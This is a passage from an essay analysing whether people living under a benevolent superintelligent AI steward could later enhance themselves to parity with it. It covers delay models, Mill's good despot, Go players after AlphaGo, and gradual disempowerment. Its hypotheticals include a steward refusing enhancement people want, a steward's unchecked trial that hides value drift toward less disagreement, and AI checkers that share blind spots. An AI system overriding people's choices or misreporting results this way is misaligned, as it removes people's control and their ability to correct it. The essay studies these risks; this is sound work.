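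People could design a capability limit into the steward instead of waiting for it to reach physical limits, as Goertzel did with his AI Nanny. If the Nanny stayed at ten times human capability, humans with an h of only 0.05 could catch up in 46 years. The Nanny would have to allow this, and they would have to start by about year 150 to finish before the handover.

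## Does waiting make enhancement easier?

People can receive an enhancement without understanding it, so enhancement may depend more on good science than on skilled people. A steward could keep improving the science while people waited. Surgeons clear blocked arteries far more safely now than they did fifty years ago, and someone whose grandparents had let their skills lapse might likewise be enhanced more safely than the grandparents could have been.

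The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplies two premises for this argument, though he wrote neither to defend life under a steward. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he predicted that superintelligence would bring "explosive progress in all scientific and technological fields". *Deep Utopia* (2024) adds that at technological maturity "human nature becomes entirely malleable". *A Solved World*, Arena Magazine's review of that book, describes people who can alter their cognitive capacities by thought alone. If both premises hold, people who wait long enough could enhance almost any human mind to match the steward's.

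Lost skills would then make little difference. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, a steward 150 times as capable as a trained person is 5 units ahead of her. If her untrained great-grandson is half as capable as she was, he is 5.7 units behind. If the steward has stopped improving and enhancement adds 0.15 units a year, he would reach parity in 38 years, compared with 33 for her. A technology that could write knowledge directly into the brain might remove that five-year difference.

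### How long a wait is worthwhile

Waiting for faster methods makes sense only if an early method is dangerous or rules out a later one. Otherwise, it is quicker to start now and switch later. Suppose the steward has stopped improving with the gap at 3. Today's methods close the gap by 0.05 a year, and methods available in 20 years will close it by 0.15 a year. People who use today's methods throughout need 60 years, and people who wait for the better ones need 40, including the wait. People who start now and switch when the better methods arrive need about 33.

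Safety is a better reason to wait. In the earlier illustrative calculation, the chance of success was fixed and people could learn whether enhancement would work. Suppose instead that they can't learn this, but the steward's science steadily reduces the risk. The payoffs (100 for success, −200 for failure, 0 for permanent stewardship) and the 1% yearly chance of losing the choice stay the same. If enhancement today has a 30% chance of failure, its expected value is 10.

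| Time for science to halve the risk | Best wait | Risk by then | Value at best wait | Value after 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 years | 1% | 88 | 13 |
| 10 years | 28 years | 4% | 66 | 13 |
| 50 years | 55 years | 14% | 33 | 13 |

Waiting a few decades can make enhancement several times as valuable. Waiting two centuries is hardly better than not waiting at all, because by then people will probably have lost the option to enhance. If science took more than about 620 years to halve the risk, enhancing immediately would be better than waiting.

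Bostrom found a similar pattern in his models of when to launch superintelligence. A long wait is unnecessary if safety research progresses very quickly, and achieves little if it progresses very slowly. He expects progress to be fastest just after researchers have a working system to study, and to slow once they have solved the easier problems. If enhancement research went the same way, most of the benefit of waiting would come soon after the steward had real procedures to test. He also finds that when tests can reveal danger, choosing the launch date based on their results works better than fixing it in advance, which is another argument against a fixed term like Goertzel's.

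Technology might also rescue people who die during the wait. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend brain preservation to the dying as part of their case against rushing to build superintelligence. They claim that an AI capable of offering immortality could "almost surely restore somebody from an appropriately preserved brain", but they give no evidence. In 2018 a research company won a prize for preserving a pig's brain so well that its connections remained visible under an electron microscope. But the chemicals that hold the structure in place also kill the tissue, so restoring a person preserved this way would probably mean emulating her brain. She would then have survived only if an upload is the same person as the original, which is an unsettled question.

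### Would the steward still help?

A society that had let its own laboratories close could get enhancement only from its AI steward, and only if the steward were still willing to provide it. The essay *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argues that an aligned superintelligence must either have locked-in values or be corrigible, meaning that it does what its masters say and lets them change its goals. Locked-in values would protect a promise of enhancement, but if the designers had left enhancement out or defined it badly, nobody could correct the mistake 150 years later. A corrigible steward would accept the correction, but only from its masters.

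An essay from the research organisation Forethought favours AIs that revise their moral judgements through reflection, because AIs that don't might lock in the moral beliefs of 21st-century humans. A reflective steward could come to value parity even if its designers had never thought of it. It could also conclude that parity was a mistake, and people unable to follow its reasoning could not tell whether it was right.

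A steward could refuse out of benevolence, too. Suppose that it cares only about people's welfare, and that life in its care is worth 90 on a scale where successful enhancement is worth 100 and failure −200. It would then refuse any procedure with more than a 3.3% risk of failure. If the steward raised the value of life in its care to 99, the limit would fall to 0.33%. The better the steward looks after people, the safer enhancement has to be before the steward will allow it. People who wanted parity for its own sake might accept a larger risk, but the steward would make the decision.

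Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people would be unfree even under a steward that never refused them. He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, whether or not it ever does. By this standard, people who could enhance themselves only with the steward's permission would not control the choice that delay is meant to preserve.

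Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that a perfectly good God would dominate people in the same sense, so anyone who would welcome such a God has to reject part of Sparrow's argument. This is a fair challenge to the idea that domination is always bad. It is less helpful for deciding whether to delay enhancement, because Luck's God is good by definition, whereas people have to find out whether their steward is good. If domination is bad, parity may be the way to end it, which is a reason not to make parity depend on the steward's permission.

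### Trusting what nobody understands

People often accept treatments that nobody fully understands. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) mention in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and still use lithium that way. Heidari and Mohseni would call such a treatment "verified" but not yet "understood", and would let doctors use it while researchers kept trying to explain it. By analogy, people could accept an enhancement before any human understood it.

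But human doctors tested those treatments and kept monitoring the patients. Anyone can see that lithium calms a manic patient within weeks, but doctors needed decades, medical records and kidney specialists to recognise that years of use can damage the kidneys. A society with no medical researchers of its own might never have discovered the link.

Heidari and Mohseni also explain why relying on an AI differs from relying on a human expert. When a patient trusts a neurologist, at least one person understands the treatment, and other neurologists can question her and hold her to account. If no human understands an AI's findings, people can ask the AI to explain them but cannot tell whether the explanation is sound or merely persuasive. Heidari and Mohseni conclude that confirming an AI's accuracy and aims requires a check that does not rest wholly on the AI. They would give priority to understanding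 findings whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse, which clearly includes findings used to make lasting changes to the brain. They would let researchers postpone understanding in an emergency, but that exception does not cover a society that has already waited 150 years for parity.

Consent raises the same problem. Few patients understand an operation in detail before they agree to it, but they can ask a second surgeon, and regulators and courts can punish the first if she misled them. If the steward fills all of these roles, people can still agree to the operation, but they have only the steward's account of what they are agreeing to.

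### A worked case

In a hypothetical case, the steward offers a treatment in year 150 that grows new connections in the brain and lets people hold fifty ideas in mind at once. Over several years, the treatment also makes people less inclined to disagree with the steward. The steward concludes, from simulations no human can follow, that the treatment is safe and leaves people's values intact. It is honest, but its designers taught it to treat contentment with its decisions as a sign of mental health, so it does not see the drop in disagreement as a flaw.

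Such an error is quite possible in a benevolent system. Sparrow warns that fixing an AI's motives increases the risk that its idea of people's interests will differ from their own. The treatment is also an unusually large intervention. The online essay *Biological superintelligence the holy grail of AI safety* suggests that upgrading a mind could affect a person more than any psychoactive drug, and that preserving her values and character would be a problem closely related to AI alignment.

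Suppose that a human research community of 2,000 neuroscientists, psychologists and statisticians still works independently of the steward. They cannot evaluate the treatment's design, but they can run a trial. They write their own tests, including one of how readily people object to a bad decision. Before treatment, each volunteer writes down which changes in herself she would regard as damage. The researchers randomly assign volunteers to receive the treatment or wait, and they keep the data themselves.

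To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, researchers need about 16/d² people in each group. With 400 in each, they would probably detect a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in people's willingness to object, a change so small that friends might not notice it. If none of 3,000 treated people suffers a particular injury, the researchers can also be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one person in 1,000. Detecting a change that takes ten years to appear would require a ten-year trial, but a society that has waited 150 years has time to run one.

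These researchers could also fail, most obviously if none of them thought to test for disagreement. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, concludes that human oversight catches errors only when people look at the right part of the process, trust the system to the right degree and keep a record of how well they tell good work from bad. The researchers could build that record on animal treatments by mixing designs known to be faulty with sound ones and counting how many of the faulty ones they caught.

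If the steward itself recruits the volunteers, chooses the tests and reports the results, it may not measure willingness to object, or it may record a decline as an improvement. The treated people may sincerely say they are glad they had the treatment, and their relatives may notice that they argue less and take this for maturity. This can happen even if nobody lies and everyone consents. As more people have the treatment, fewer are left who might complain about its effects, so the decline becomes harder to detect.

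A defender of delay could answer that these people already trust the steward with their food, safety and lives, so trusting it with their brains adds little risk. That is true if the danger is a hostile steward, which could harm them anyway, but much less convincing if the steward is honest and fallible. The steward can learn from a power grid failure because everyone notices it at once, whereas a gradual change in people's values produces no such signal. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* similarly says that leaving decisions to AIs requires systems with good judgement even where feedback is poor or absent.

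### What could replace the experts?

Two papers on AI-run science give reasons to doubt that using other AI systems to check the steward's work would be enough. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), which describes a tool for overseeing AI-generated papers, warns that automated reviewers may reproduce the errors of the work they review. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) argues that an AI checker needs checking too, and that the "recursion bottoms out at human judgment".

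How much AI checkers help depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose 10% of the treatments the steward believes to be safe are flawed, and checkers approve every sound treatment but miss a share m of the flawed ones. The share of approved treatments that are flawed is then 0.1m/(0.9 + 0.1m). In the last two rows of the table, a fifth of all flaws lie in a blind spot that the AI checkers share, perhaps because they learned from the same data. The numbers are illustrative.

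| Checkers | Flaws missed | Approved treatments that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| None besides the steward | 100% | 10% |
| Human researchers who catch half of all flaws | 50% | 5.3% |
| Three AIs with unrelated errors, each catching 90% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Three AIs that share a blind spot and each catch 90% of other flaws | 20% | 2.2% |
| The same three AIs, plus humans who catch half of what they miss | 10% | 1.1% |

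Three independent AIs would do far better than the human researchers. But adding a hundred more AIs with the same blind spot would barely change the 2.2%, while fairly weak human checkers would halve it if they made different mistakes. Rival teams could build independent AI checkers before the delay began and store them where the steward could not alter them. After 150 years, though, these checkers might be too weak to follow the steward's science.

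Mathematics is an exception to the claim that checking must end in people judging the work itself. People can verify a proof too long for any of them to follow by running it through a small program that they can inspect. But as Heidari and Mohseni point out, this shows only that a formal statement has been proved, and someone still has to judge whether the statement captures what people meant. Checking an enhancement this way would require a formal statement about neurons that means "she still has her own values", and nobody knows how to write one.

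Enhancing people in small steps would let those who had taken one step judge the next, and the first volunteers might become the experts that society lacked. If each step doubled a person's capability, eight steps would more than close a gap of 5, and ten years of observation after each would make the process last 80 years. Small errors could build up over those steps. A trial with 400 people in each group would probably miss a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, but eight such shifts in the same direction would add up to 0.8. Researchers could miss this drift entirely if they compared each new group only with the one before it. If they compared it with people who had taken none of the steps, they would need only about 25 people in each group to detect the drift, provided that enough people had declined enhancement.

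The steps would also have to be reversible in practice. A surgeon can remove an implant, but that doesn't undo what the patient learned or came to want while she had it, and the patient may refuse the surgery. An emulated person could save a copy of herself before each change, which would make mistakes much easier to undo. But restoring the copy would mean switching off the changed person, who might object.

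Laypeople could judge some results themselves. If an enhanced volunteer claims to have found the factors of a very large number, anyone with a simple computer program can multiply them to check. Relatives can count seizures and deaths. Laypeople would find it much harder to detect a small change in character across thousands of people, which requires random assignment, careful records and some statistics. But amateurs could learn these methods from old textbooks in a few years, whereas rebuilding neuroscience could take generations. If a society could preserve only one scientific skill during the delay, it might do best to preserve the ability to run a trial.

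### Repairs people can check

Better technology could repair losses when people can tell whether the repair has worked. Someone who has regained mathematical ability, for example, can solve problems that others can check. A restored ability to judge the steward may be harder to check. The steward might revive neuroscientists who had their brains preserved in year one, or turn a thousand laypeople into neuroscientists. If nobody could test them independently, society would have to rely on the steward's assurance that their judgement was sound.

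Successful enhancement would eventually end this dependence, since people who had reached parity could examine the procedure that got them there. But people whose judgement the procedure had damaged might examine it and find nothing wrong. Society would need unenhanced people who had kept their own records and tests from before the first treatment to tell the two outcomes apart, and a steward that would stop if those people objected.

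## Would people still want parity after generations of being looked after?

Even if an AI steward could enhance people safely, it would not bring them closer to parity unless someone asked it to. People in the first years of a delay might want parity badly, but their great-grandchildren, having grown up safe, healthy and far less capable than the steward, might see no reason to pursue it.

Chalmers thought a similar loss of interest might prevent the Singularity, as might a deliberate decision not to create more intelligent successors. He called these motivational defeaters, as distinct from situational defeaters such as catastrophes and resource shortages. People under a steward might lose interest in enhancement because greater ability would bring them too little, because they had stopped wanting something they had always gone without, or because they had got out of the habit of thinking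 about anything important.

### Falling returns to ability

A surgeon trains for years because patients do better in trained hands. Under a steward, they would do better still in the steward's hands. If whoever is better at a task always does it, the practical gain from raising a person's capability from h₁ to h₂ is

gain = max(h₂, K) − max(h₁, K)

where K is the steward's capability. The gain is zero as long as h₂ stays below K. In the earlier example of enhancement in ten-year steps, with a steward 150 times as capable as a person, the first seven doublings gain people nothing in practice. Only the eighth, 70 years after the first, takes them past the steward. Someone who wanted enhancement for its practical benefits would have little reason to take the first step.

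The formula is too pessimistic in one respect. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that a country can gain from trade even with a partner that makes everything more efficiently, because the partner gains by concentrating on what it does best. Human work could keep some value under a steward for the same reason, but only if the steward's time is scarce. If the steward can cheaply run more copies of itself, an hour of human work is worth no more than the computing needed to replace it.

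Some reasons for wanting to be cleverer don't depend on outperforming the steward. Many people enjoy understanding things. Others want to be ahead of their neighbours, a motive that the bioethicist Søren Holm emphasised. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) quotes his view that such improvements raise a person's social status only until most people share them. This rivalry could survive under a steward, but it gives people a reason to pass one another, not to reach parity with the steward. Greater ability would also help people catch the steward's mistakes. However, one checker among millions can expect to make little difference, so most people might leave the checking to others, as many voters do with the details of policy.

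### Wanting what is available

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster analysed how people come to want only what they can get, which he called adaptive preference formation. The fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He doesn't notice the change, so it differs from a deliberate decision to be content with less. It also differs from learning. Someone who has tried city life and prefers the country will probably go on preferring it, whereas the fox should like grapes again as soon as he can reach them. If Elster is right, a delay that only put enhancement out of reach would do little lasting harm to the wish for it, because the wish would return when the steward made a real offer.

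Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum studied people who had adapted to much longer deprivation. Sen cited a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, though the women were probably no healthier. Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry region of southern India who did not complain about lacking clean water because they knew of no other way to live. They began to demand better after a government programme taught them what they could ask for.

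For the women Nussbaum met, information was enough to revive a wish for something other people already had. People under a steward would have no enhanced neighbours to envy. They would also lack something no human has ever had, so their contentment would be less obviously a distortion.

Californian electricity customers show how strongly people can favour what they are used to. In a survey that Bostrom and Ord describe, researchers asked two groups, one with much more reliable power than the other, to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the high-reliability group, 60.2% preferred the service they had and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8% chose the high-reliability option. Customers were not randomly assigned to the groups, so some may have had good reasons to prefer their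 own service. Even so, about 40% of each group wanted a different option, which suggests that familiarity weakens the wish for change without removing it.

### Mill's good despot

John Stuart Mill gave the fullest argument that people stop using their minds when someone else governs them well. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he attacked the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if only the despot were good. He granted his opponents just laws, light taxes, excellent officials and a ruler of "superhuman mental activity".

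1. Under such a ruler, what ordinary people think about public affairs has no effect.
2. All but a few people in each generation need the prospect of some practical use before they will make a serious mental effort.
3. So most people stop thinking about anything beyond their private business.
4. People care about what they act on, so their sympathies shrink along with their field of action.
5. Their attention moves to material comfort and, once they have that, to amusement.
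6. Within a few generations, a nation that had achieved something higher loses the qualities that made it possible.

Mill concluded that in an advanced country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because it weakens people more. He thought the Romans would have rebelled against Tiberius if nearly two generations of mild rule under Augustus had not sapped their spirit.

The first step applies even more strongly to an AI steward. Mill's monarch has only 24 hours in a day and needs a trained bureaucracy, so at least some of his subjects learn to govern. A steward would need no officials. Mill also expected people to keep using their wits to earn a living and run a household, but a steward could take over much of that work.

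The historical evidence for the last step is poor. Mill assumed that Asian peoples had stagnated under despots, a prejudice common in colonial Britain, where he had spent most of his career working for the East India Company. Rome does not clearly support him either. Ptolemy and Galen worked in the second century, long after Augustus, and European and Arab scholars studied their work for more than a thousand years. Mill could reply that Ptolemy and Galen were among the few exceptions he allowed.

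His argument is also about mental effort, but a person could receive an enhancement without making any effort. A lazy person might gladly accept a better memory. The argument still supports a weaker claim, that people with no use for the intelligence they have lack an obvious reason to want more. This claim fits the short experiments in which people gave up sooner after working with an AI.

Mill gave a reason to think the wish could revive. He argued that exercising a faculty makes people want to use it more freely, so any education worth the name eventually makes them demand control over their own lives. He pointed out that Jesuits had taught the leading French philosophers of the eighteenth century. If he is right, a steward that taught people well could not keep them content to be looked after, and the premise that motivation fades would be false. Mill also accepted a temporary dictator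 who used all his power to remove the obstacles to freedom. Chiu and Taylor's *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* traces this exception through his work and describes a ruler who cultivates the virtues that democracy requires, including industriousness and a sense of nationality. Goertzel's AI Nanny would not qualify as such a ruler because it has no mandate to educate anyone.

Alexis de Tocqueville described a similar danger two decades before Mill, but under an elected government. *Democracy in America* imagines a mild, far-sighted power that provides for people's needs and manages their main concerns. This power would resemble a parent if it prepared people for adulthood, but it keeps them children. It makes the exercise of free choice "less useful and less frequent", and people often come to see this as a benefit.

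Tocqueville thought that elections would not save people who had given up managing their own affairs, because they could hardly choose good rulers. The same objection applies to a steward that decided everything else itself but held a vote on enhancement every 50 years. He thought freedom in small matters was, if anything, more necessary than freedom in great ones, since people meet small restrictions every day. A steward that followed his advice would leave schools, streets and local quarrels to the people concerned, even where it could handle them better.

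### Chess and Go

Chess and Go offer a partial test of Mill's second step, that people make little mental effort unless they expect it to have some practical use. Machines have been better than every human at both for years, and people still study the games.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The website Chess.com opened ten years later and passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Many of those accounts are inactive, and the site owed much of its growth to cheap internet access, the pandemic and a popular television series about a chess prodigy. Still, the game did not decline after Deep Blue's win, which suggests that people don't play only because a human might be the best player in the world.

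The evidence from Go is more detailed. AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and strong programs became available to players the following year. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They used another superhuman program, KataGo, to score each move:

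quality = 100 − (win rate after the program's best move − win rate after the human's move)

A move that cuts the player's chance of winning by five percentage points scores 95. Average move quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016–2017. Players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the first new move in a game scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, new moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6, which almost closed the gap.

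Shin and colleagues found signs that players improved by more than memorising the program's moves. Quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from the program's choice. It rose between moves 21 and 50, when almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line. The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go, suggests that players improved when they could observe the AI's reasoning.

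Professional Go players still work at the game. According to The Asia Business Daily, Korea's national team now does 70 to 80% of its training with AI. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026) reports that AI has opened up training to more people and that more women are rising through the ranks as a result. But these players may be losing some independence. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals who copy AI's moves instead of developing their own style, and says that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, chooses the same move as AI more than 37% of the time.

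Shin and colleagues measured how well people played, though, not how much they wanted to play. Players who became discouraged and quit do not appear in the later data. Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and later told an interviewer, "I could no longer enjoy the game", as quoted in a MetaFilter post by bq (2024), *Defeated by A.I., a Legend in the Board Game Go Warns*. One reader replied that loving Go because you might become the best in the world differs from loving it because you enjoy playing with people. Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, says that Go became even more popular in Korea after AlphaGo beat him, but he wrote this for Google, which owns AlphaGo's developer.

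Other fields may not go the same way, for several reasons. ABC 17 News reports that Go players train with AI but may not use it in competition, and that a cheating accusation at the Chunlan Cup led players to call AI-assisted cheating a threat to the sport. Go still rewards human ability because the players compete only with one another, but a hospital could not ban a better AI surgeon just to keep medicine interesting for human surgeons. Games also give quick and clear feedback, and the data cover only about five years after AlphaGo, when most professionals had learned the game without it.

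More importantly, people can want to play well without wanting parity. Go professionals improved, but as Scientific American notes, perhaps not by enough to beat the best programs consistently, and they seem content to compete with other humans. Go is good evidence that people under a steward could keep thinking hard, which Mill doubted. But a society could have lively schools, laboratories and tournaments without wanting to match the steward.

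### If later people freely say no

Suppose that in year 150 the steward offers everyone safe enhancement, explains it honestly and pressures no one, and nobody accepts. A defender of delay can say that people still had the choice and made it.

The case for accepting their decision is strong. Everyone's preferences, including those of people who now want parity, come from an upbringing they did not choose. Few people today regret that they cannot track a deer or recite an epic from memory, though their ancestors might have pitied them. People in year 150 would also know what life under a steward is like, while people today can only guess. If they are content and do no harm, it is hard to see why their ancestors should be entitled to overrule them.

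However, an adapted preference may reflect the conditions that produced it more than what is good for the person who has it. Few people would conclude from Sen's survey that the widows needed no doctors. One test is whether people would still hold a preference if they understood how they had come to hold it. Someone might reconsider her indifference to parity if she learned that it came from schools that never mentioned parity, but not if she learned that it came from a happy life with plenty to do.

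People who refused parity would also be refusing something they had never experienced. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour. Such inexperience gives a refusal less weight, but people who favour parity today have not experienced it either.

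Even if later people should be free to refuse parity, the delay may not have kept the choice open, as it was meant to. Waiting has option value only if the later decision depends on what people learn in the meantime. If life under a steward would lead them to refuse parity whatever the evidence showed, then choosing to delay amounts to deciding against parity.

Loss of interest could reverse the result of the earlier illustrative calculation, in which enhancement had an 80% chance of going well, waiting 30 years was worth 59 and enhancing at once was worth 40. Suppose the 1% yearly risk covers every way of losing the choice except loss of interest, and let w be the probability that people who learn that enhancement is safe still want it. Waiting is then worth 59w, which is less than the value of enhancing at once if w is below about 0.68. Anyone who thinks that a contented refusal settles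 the matter will reject this calculation, because it gives life under the steward a value of 0 even when the people living it prefer it to any alternative.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord proposed a test for status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. If someone thinks that raising human intelligence would make things worse overall, but that lowering it wouldn't make them better, she is claiming that the present level happens to be better than anything slightly above or below it. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so she should be able to explain it, and if she can't, her view is probably due to bias.

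People in year 150 who refused enhancement could take this test. Most would presumably also refuse a drug that made them duller, and would have to explain why their present level was best. They might say that the change is risky, that the transition would be disruptive, or that someone enhanced so far would no longer be the same person. Bostrom and Ord think such replies fail for moderate enhancement. They point out that children change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. But they concede that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, and parity with a steward would be one. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) argues that opponents can answer the challenge in another way, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord suppose.

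People under a steward could also pass the test in a more worrying way, by not caring whether their capability rose or fell. If the steward does everything better anyway, halving or doubling their own capability makes little practical difference. Someone indifferent to both changes is not claiming that the present level is best, so the test finds no bias.

Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, begins with a poison in the water supply that causes mild brain damage. People accept a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison disappears, and they will become cleverer than they were before the poisoning unless they prevent it. Hardly anyone would want to put the poison back. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the enhancement would have been good even without the poison.

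Under a steward, disuse could lower people's reasoning ability as the poison does. People might accept a therapy that restored the ability they had in year one, and then welcome good schools that took them above that level. But the argument works only if they see the decline as a loss. People who are poisoned remember being well, but disuse would act over generations, so people in year 150 might regard their own level as normal.

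The reversal test also applies to people today who find the prospect of such dependence repugnant. If they think more dependence would be bad, they need to consider whether less would be good. Few would give up hospitals, supermarkets and calculators to be more self-reliant, although a medieval farmer who built his own house might have thought people today helpless. They too need a reason to think the present amount of dependence is about right. They might answer that people now depend on other people, whom they can question, replace and perhaps equal, and that this would not be true of a steward. That is a reasonable answer, but it is an objection to losing control, not to the contentment of people who are looked after.

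### A willing minority

Enhancement differs from most political choices because one person can have it while her neighbour declines, so a general loss of interest would matter much less. If one person in a million still wanted parity, a population of eight billion would include 8,000 such people, enough to fill the trials described earlier. Mill's own argument allows for a few people in each generation who think for pleasure. The models in which societies settle into stable delegation describe typical behaviour and do not rule out such people.

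Chalmers argued that a single advanced AI system that strongly valued creating its successors could overcome everyone else's lack of interest, unless other systems were in a position to stop it. A minority that wanted parity would be in much the same position, because it would need the steward's permission and the majority might oppose granting it for the same security reasons that led to the delay. The majority could also object that enhancement would increase inequality. Bostrom and Ord argue that the possibility of unequal access is not enough to condemn enhancement, but they note that their test is limited because, for someone of average welfare, a change in either direction makes society less equal. If the steward had made everyone roughly equal, that would be true of almost every volunteer.

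The minority would also have to persist for generations. The Amish, who restrict their use of modern technology, show that a small group can do this among people who live differently. They numbered about 5,000 in the United States in 1900 and around 400,000 in North America by 2024. They teach their own children, marry within the group and keep most of their young people. But Wisconsin prosecuted Amish parents for taking their children out of school after the eighth grade, and they needed a 1972 US Supreme Court ruling to protect the practice. A minority that wanted parity would need similar protection, and it would also have to maintain laboratories, which is harder than maintaining farms.

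## Would the institutions and resources that parity needs still exist?

A minority that still wanted parity in year 150 would need more than a steward with the right technology. It would also need:

- research and training led by people, so that someone could run a trial and judge the results
- a body with the authority to approve enhancement, as regulators approve medicines today
- legal standing, meaning a right to enhancement that people could enforce without first winning the steward over
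- enough computing power, energy and matter to run minds as capable as the steward's

Practice and good teaching could preserve the research. Authority, rights and resources depend on who holds power and property, and people could lose all three while living very well.

### What the law allows today

Few countries would have a body able to approve the more powerful genetic methods when the delay begins. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting child can pass the change on. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a 2020 survey, found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. Five of the 75 allowed exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted the practice. Biopolitical Times' *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*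 notes that 29 European countries have also signed the Oviedo Convention, a binding treaty against it.

Japan tightened its rules on gene-edited embryos in July 2026. Anyone who implants one can go to prison for up to ten years, though basic research remains legal, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. In the United States, no federal law explicitly bans research on heritable editing, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may not consider applications for clinical trials of it, according to ISCT's *The likely future of heritable human genome editing* (2025). Congress imposes this restriction through the agency's budget, and the spending bill for 2027 includes it again, as FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* reports.

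*New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes two studies in which researchers changed single letters of DNA in human embryos with unprecedented precision, though scientists still see significant obstacles to doing this safely. Several start-ups want to offer embryo editing, and Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that some supporters hope for smarter children as well as healthier ones.

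A defender of delay can therefore say that a steward who postponed enhancement would take away little that people now have, and for heritable editing this is largely true. But people can repeal their own bans. The American restriction lapses unless Congress renews it, and the bioethicist Tsutomu Sawai expects that new safety data could justify revising Japan's, according to UA.News' *Japan to introduce penalties for reproductive genome editing*. Designers could unintentionally make a temporary ban permanent if they told a steward to uphold existing law and strongly inhibited it from changing its goals.

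### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives two reasons why governments and economies serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and governments and companies depend on human work and cooperation. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it can't safely neglect them entirely. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect it may matter more than elections.

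They expect AI to remove the dependence in small steps, which nobody has to plan:

1. AI does more and more jobs better and more cheaply than people, and companies and states that refuse to use it fall behind.
2. Less income goes to workers, so governments raise more of their revenue from AI profits and less from citizens.
3. AI takes over much of the work of the police, the army and the courts, where human officials could once have refused an order.
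4. Elections continue, but a government loses less by ignoring the voters.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and answer less to their citizens. They also mention South Korea and Taiwan, whose autocratic governments invested in schooling because they needed educated workers. That schooling helped both countries become democracies two generations later. These cases are suggestive, but Norway is one exception. It has earned large oil revenues for half a century and is still a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions are older than its oil industry. If so, institutions set up to research and approve enhancement would be more likely to last if they were well established before the steward took over.

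In enhancement research, the mechanism would affect training first. Universities train neuroscientists largely because hospitals, companies and governments want to employ them. Kulveit and colleagues expect "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to replace it. A student who needs ten years to qualify has little reason to start if she thinks AI will be doing the job five years from now. The supply of researchers could therefore shrink before any AI steward existed.

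People would also lose ways to pressure whoever approves treatments. In the late 1980s, American AIDS activists got the FDA to speed up access to experimental drugs. They had votes and publicity, and the drug companies needed patients as trial volunteers and customers. A steward that saw no need for enhancement would need neither volunteers nor customers for it, and a strike by workers it could easily replace would achieve nothing. Going to court might not help either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if AI systems write and interpret the law, people may be unable to use it without AI assistance. Someone claiming a right to enhancement might then need the steward's help to sue it.

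This account only partly fits a benevolent steward, because competition drives the process and a single steward in charge of the world could end that competition. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that people would lose power even if every AI faithfully served its own user and developer. But a steward that served humanity as a whole could keep a university open after the economy had stopped needing it, much as governments pay for museums. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit's, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. That objection has less force here, because the delay begins only once an AI can already run human affairs.

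Under a benevolent steward, the institutions might survive, but people would no longer have much leverage over them. The institutions would depend on the steward's continued willingness to support them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a government protects people from economic losses by distributing the wealth that AI produces, which makes them more dependent on the government. If a steward paid for independent laboratories, the researchers would likewise depend for their income on the system they were supposed to check. They would be more independent if they owned their resources.

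### A good life on a small allotment

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that people may live well for as long as the universe allows and still never be able to grow to the level of the strongest AIs. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The AIs that end up in charge care about humanity at least a little.
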